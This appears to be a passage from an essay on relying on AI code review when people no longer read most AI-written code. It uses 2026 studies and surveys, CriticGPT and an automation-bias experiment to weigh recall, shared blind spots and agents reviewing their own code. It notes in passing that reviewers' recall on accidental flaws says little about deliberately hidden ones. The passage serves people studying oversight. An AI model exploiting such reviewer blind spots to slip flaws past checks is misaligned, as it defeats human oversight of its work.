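3. The reviewer misses few flaws, and people know roughly how many and of what kind.
4. The reviewer's misses differ from the author's mistakes.
5. People treat a clean review as partial evidence.

People would not need AI review as a substitute if they could read all the code themselves. If any of the other premises is false, a review that finds no flaws is weaker evidence that the code is sound than it appears to be.

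### More code than people read

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), a study from Carnegie Mellon and Stanford, followed a mid-sized software company. In June 2025 its chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer with AI. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, the company labelled about 90% of its pull requests as AI-authored.

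The number of pull requests grew 3.1-fold from early 2025, while the number of reviewers grew 1.5-fold. The share of pull requests with at least one human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with an AI review rose from about 19% to about 84%.

People still reviewed more pull requests than before. If the percentages and the growth in volume start from the same baseline, there were 310 pull requests later for every 100 at first, with the number people reviewed rising from 89 to 211 and the number no person reviewed rising from 11 to 99. The share of pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer also fell, from about 39% to 21%. The median reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved roughly twice as many without comment. The company encouraged AI use and set no limit on AI spending, so the shift was probably larger there than at most firms.

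*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) found something similar in the open-source AI projects of 224 organizations. The median regular contributor submitted 183% more code in the second quarter of 2026 than in early 2024. Over the same period, human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier rate on pull requests with traces of AI use, and to 46% on the others. Multiplying these figures gives 1.0 to 1.3 times as many comments as before, though this is a rough estimate because it combines a median with an overall rate. Both studies suggest that people write little more in code review than they used to, so each line receives less comment as the amount of code grows.

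On GitHub, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, counted who reviewed pull requests in projects with at least 100 stars (users' bookmarks):

| Pull requests | No review | AI reviewers only | At least one person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-written, all projects | 61% | 23% | 16% |
| Agent-written, projects with both kinds | 29% | 41% | 30% |
| Human-written, projects with both kinds | 35% | 35% | 31% |

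The 61% seems to depend heavily on which projects use agents. Within the same projects, people helped review nearly equal shares of agent-written and human-written requests. But 26% of the human comments on agent-written requests told an AI agent to do something, such as fix a failing check, compared with under 2% on human-written ones. A count of human comments therefore overstates how much people evaluate agents' code.

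*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) describes a November 2026 survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders. LeadDev, a publisher for software managers, ran the survey, and CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored it. Of the respondents, 47% said their organizations rely on AI agents to review code that those agents wrote, yet 82% said developers still manually review most or all AI-generated code before merging it. Manual reviewers often don't fully understand the code, since 58% said they understand its intent but not every detail, and 11% mostly check that it runs and passes tests. The 47% figure is uncertain because an earlier 2026 LeadDev report found that only 28% of respondents used AI tools for code review at all. The difference could come from rapid growth, a different sample or different wording.

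People do not read all AI-written code, but it is too strong to say that they cannot. A company could merge only as much code as its reviewers can read, and give up some of the speed that AI brings. The claim is true of organizations that have decided not to limit merges this way.

### Checking compared with writing

Trębacz and colleagues argue that writing a correct change takes a broad search and many tokens, while showing that a change is wrong usually takes a specific suspicion and a check. For example, a function that reads dates has to handle every format, but a reviewer can show that it is wrong with one date it misreads. In their tests, the OpenAI reviewer found a large share of known severe issues with a small fraction of the tokens the model used to write the code.

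OpenAI's earlier work on CriticGPT also supports AI review. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained CriticGPT, a GPT-4 model, to criticize code that ChatGPT had written. They paid contractors to plant subtle bugs in such code, then compared CriticGPT's critiques with those of other contractors, who had a median of five years' Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. CriticGPT caught more of the planted bugs. On code with ChatGPT's natural errors, raters preferred its critiques to human ones 63% of the time. However, it also invented more bugs and raised more trivial points than people did.

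In this 2024 result, a model reviewed short pieces of code better than these contractors, but that does not show that reviewing is easier for a model than writing. McAleese and colleagues gave CriticGPT no access to other files and did not study bugs spread over many lines, so the experiment offers little evidence about long files.

A more basic difficulty is that a reviewer needs to find only one flaw to reject a program but must find every serious flaw to clear it. Suppose a file has five flaws and a reviewer has an independent 60% chance of finding each. The reviewer will find at least one 99% of the time (1 − 0.4⁵) and all five 8% of the time (0.6⁵). Checking code may take much less work than writing it if the aim is to reject bad code. But someone who wants to rely on code they haven't read needs the reviewer to find all the serious flaws, and the OpenAI argument gives little reason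 to think this is easy.

Omissions and wrong intent are even harder to find from code alone. Suppose a company has promised to delete customers' records after 30 days, and a model writes a program that stores them correctly but never deletes them. Every line does what it appears to do, so a reviewer can find the flaw only if it knows about the promise. In a talk on the OpenAI reviewer, Trębacz acknowledged that it often doesn't know what the developer intended and has to make "calculated guesses".

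*AI Cannot Review What Humans Catch* (2026) provides some evidence from a related task, reviewing files that instruct coding agents. About 25% of human reviewers' comments concerned something missing from the files, compared with 5% of AI reviewers' comments. Three AI reviewers with access to the full repository raised between 1.3% and 3.9% of 1,912 concerns that people had raised about the same changes. The scoring was strict, and prose instructions have no tests to fail, so recall on program code should be higher. But the result fits the idea that models are better at checking what a file contains than at noticing what is missing from it.

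A written specification would remove part of the problem, because the reviewer could compare the code with it. People would then have to check that the specification describes what they want, though it is usually much shorter than the program.

### Few misses, and known ones

The best reviewers on most of the benchmarks described earlier missed more than half of the listed flaws, and older models in the controlled position test missed flaws more often when they were near the end of a file. These results suggest that AI reviewers miss many flaws, although the strongest current models may do much better.

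As the volume of code grows, a reviewer also has to find a larger share of flaws to keep the number it misses from rising. If the volume of code and the number of flaws both grow 3.1-fold, a reviewer that used to find 60% of flaws has to find 87% to miss the same number as before (1 − 0.4 / 3.1). A reviewer can therefore improve considerably from one year to the next and still let more flaws reach users.

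Some evidence from companies is more encouraging. At the company He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly as AI review expanded. Developers were also no more likely to follow their AI-written changes within two weeks with a bug fix than with a new feature. Trębacz and colleagues also report that fewer merged changes later needed bug fixes, but give no figure.

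These are reasons to doubt that quality collapsed. They are much weaker evidence about subtle flaws, because developers undo a change only after they notice something is wrong. A security flaw could remain in the code for years without affecting either measure. He and his colleagues also note that their measures miss defects, incidents and maintenance problems.

Most organizations seem to know little about what their code reviewers miss. In a survey described by Kerner, 22% of respondents said their organizations track defects that reach production, while 30% said they track how many tokens their AI tools use. 24% said their organizations track no measures of code review. A team could go back over each serious defect and record whether a person, a model or nobody had reviewed the code, as Chan and colleagues propose (discussed by Bodkin and colleagues). This would show which kinds of flaw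 the reviewer misses, but only after the flaws had caused damage. Deliberately planting flaws in code and checking whether the reviewer finds them can provide an earlier estimate.

### The same model as author and reviewer

The tests of shared blind spots described earlier suggest that a second model helps, but less than its recall alone would predict. The 47% of respondents whose organizations let an agent review its own code may get even less independent checking.

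A model that takes a fresh look at its own code can find slips, such as a forgotten case, but it will probably miss errors caused by a misconception it still has when reviewing. Recall measured on accidental flaws cannot be used to estimate how many deliberately hidden flaws a reviewer would find.

### What people do after an AI review

By October 2025, the OpenAI reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests a day, as well as every pull request inside the company. Authors changed their code after 52.7% of its comments, and more than 80% of the reactions to its comments were positive.

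The figures show that developers find many comments useful and feel free to ignore others. They don't measure how developers respond when the reviewer makes no comment, which happens on 64% of the pull requests that Codex writes by itself. Trębacz said in the talk that people were already starting to rely on the reviewer and might assume that its approval made code safe to deploy. OpenAI's indirect measure, the number of issues that still get through, did not yet suggest a large problem.

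Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested how an AI review changes what people look at. They had 29 developers review programs of 75 to 528 lines with planted issues, most of them matters of structure or documentation and the rest bugs. Some developers worked alone, and some began with a review by GPT-4. Others began with a review that covered every planted issue, which the researchers presented as automatic. Each condition had 24 reviews:

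| | No AI review | GPT-4's review first | Complete review first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planted issues found, median | 50% | 50% | usually 100% |
| Different lines that reviewers commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time, minutes | 42 | 56 | 57 |
| Average confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

GPT-4's reviews covered 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers kept all of those, they added only about 8 percentage points, or one in seven of the issues GPT-4 had missed. Developers without an AI review found half of all the issues. GPT-4 may have missed the harder ones, and the calculation mixes an average with a median, but the gap is large. Tufano and colleagues conclude that the developers focused on the places GPT-4 had pointed to and searched less elsewhere. The differences in time and confidence were not statistically significant.

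The effect could be worse in a long file. If an AI reviewer's comments cluster near the top, they may draw the human reviewer there, and both will miss flaws further down. No experiment seems to have tested this. Tufano and colleagues suggest that people should do their own review first and read the AI's afterwards, which takes more time but keeps the AI's comments from influencing where they look.

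The CriticGPT experiments had a somewhat better result. Contractors who started from the model's critique wrote more comprehensive reviews than those who worked alone. But their reviews were no more comprehensive than the model's own, and they mainly removed invented bugs and trivial points. The result may differ from the Tufano experiment's because CriticGPT found more planted bugs than the contractors did, while GPT-4 found slightly fewer than the developers did. In both experiments, people added little to the AI's recall. In Kerner's account, 74% of respondents said a person always or usually verifies what the AI tool flags. That check removes false alarms but can't catch flaws the tool didn't flag.

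Evidence from ordinary work is harder to interpret. Yu, Liu and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Lexical Metrics*, followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed AI agents' pull requests on GitHub in the first seven months of 2025. The reviewers' average approval rate rose from 30.5% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.6% in the second. The reviewers may have become less careful, but the agents may also have improved, or people may have learned to give them more suitable tasks. Four measures of the wording of the reviewers' comments, including how often they referred to specific code, did not decline.

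*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) calls for controlled studies of fatigue and automation bias (the tendency to accept a machine's judgement too readily) among people who review AI-written changes. The existing experiment was small, used a 2023-era model and excluded long files. The premise that people treat a clean review as partial evidence therefore remains largely untested, and the available evidence gives some reason to doubt it.

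### AI review as one layer

The best argument for AI review is that the alternative is often no review. If nobody was going to read a change, AI review doesn't displace human attention, and every real flaw it finds is a gain. It can be worthwhile without high recall or complete independence from the author.

An example shows how much it could add. Suppose 1,000 changes each have one flaw. People read 68% of the changes, as at the company in the Carnegie Mellon and Stanford study, and find half of the flaws in those. An AI reviewer finds 40%, and its misses are independent of theirs:

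| Arrangement | Flaws found, of 1,000 |
|---|---|
| People read 680 changes, no AI review | 340 |
| AI reviews all 1,000, nobody reads them | 400 |
| People read 680, AI reviews the other 320 | 468 |
| People read 680 first, then AI reviews all 1,000 | 604 |

The last figure would be lower if people and the AI tended to miss the same flaws. If people saw the AI's findings first and then searched as little as the developers in Tufano's study did, AI review would add almost nothing for the 680 changes they read. It would still find 128 flaws in the 320 changes they didn't read.

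In *Rethinking Code Review in the Age of AI*, Kamalı, Haratian and colleagues (2026) propose that agents inspect the code while people make the decisions at fixed points in the process. They list automation bias among the unsolved problems. The proposal is sensible, but a person who approves an agent's summary without looking further adds no check beyond the agent's own.

### AI review as the only check

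In the example, AI review alone finds more flaws than people who can read only 68% of the changes. The case against relying on it alone therefore depends on which flaws it misses and whether anyone would know it had missed them, not on its average recall.

A model is likely to miss flaws more systematically than a group of people would. One person may overlook a flaw that a colleague catches, and in the Tufano experiment, people working without AI commented on a wider variety of lines. But a model with a misconception can miss the same mistake at every company that uses it.

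Removing people from code review also removes the main way to measure the AI reviewer's recall. Estimating recall requires a list of real flaws found independently of the reviewer. If nobody reads the code, new flaws for that list would come mainly from failures in use. The reviewer's recall on new kinds of code could then fall without anyone noticing, and the premise that its misses are few and known would no longer be supported.

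Someone also has to know what the code is supposed to do and answer for it. Kerner reports that 48% of respondents hold the person who requested a change accountable when one agent writes the code, another reviews it and software merges it. That person may never have seen the code. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving AI-written changes. They also valued clear statements of who owns the code. These are stated preferences, and people may act differently under pressure.

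Bodkin and colleagues call approval without comprehension "meaningless". They propose that independent auditors pick important pieces of work at AI companies and ask the people responsible to explain them without AI assistance. If nobody on the team can explain an important part, the company would have to pause any release that depends on it. The claim about approval is too strong as a general rule, because people reasonably rely on compilers they don't understand. It is more convincing for new code with no record of use, especially code that trains or controls other AI systems.

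The strongest reply is that human reviewers should focus where a failure would do the most damage. Harjot Gill, who runs CodeRabbit, told Kerner that most of his company's low-risk changes ship without human review. The company tracks the defects each engineer introduces, and if an engineer ships risky changes without asking for a review, it sends that engineer's changes back to human reviewers. This policy relies on risk sorting and record keeping as well as AI review. Sorting is difficult in practice, as 68% of the survey's respondents said reviewers don't consistently know which changes need closer scrutiny.

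If a team lets AI review clear low-risk changes without human review, it can test that decision by having people read a random sample of the cleared changes in full. If they read 100 and find no serious flaws, the share of cleared changes with a serious flaw is probably below 3%, at a 95% confidence level. This assumes that the readers notice every serious flaw; if they notice only half, the limit is about 6%. Whether that is low enough depends on what the code does, but the team would at least have a reason to rely on the changes nobody read.
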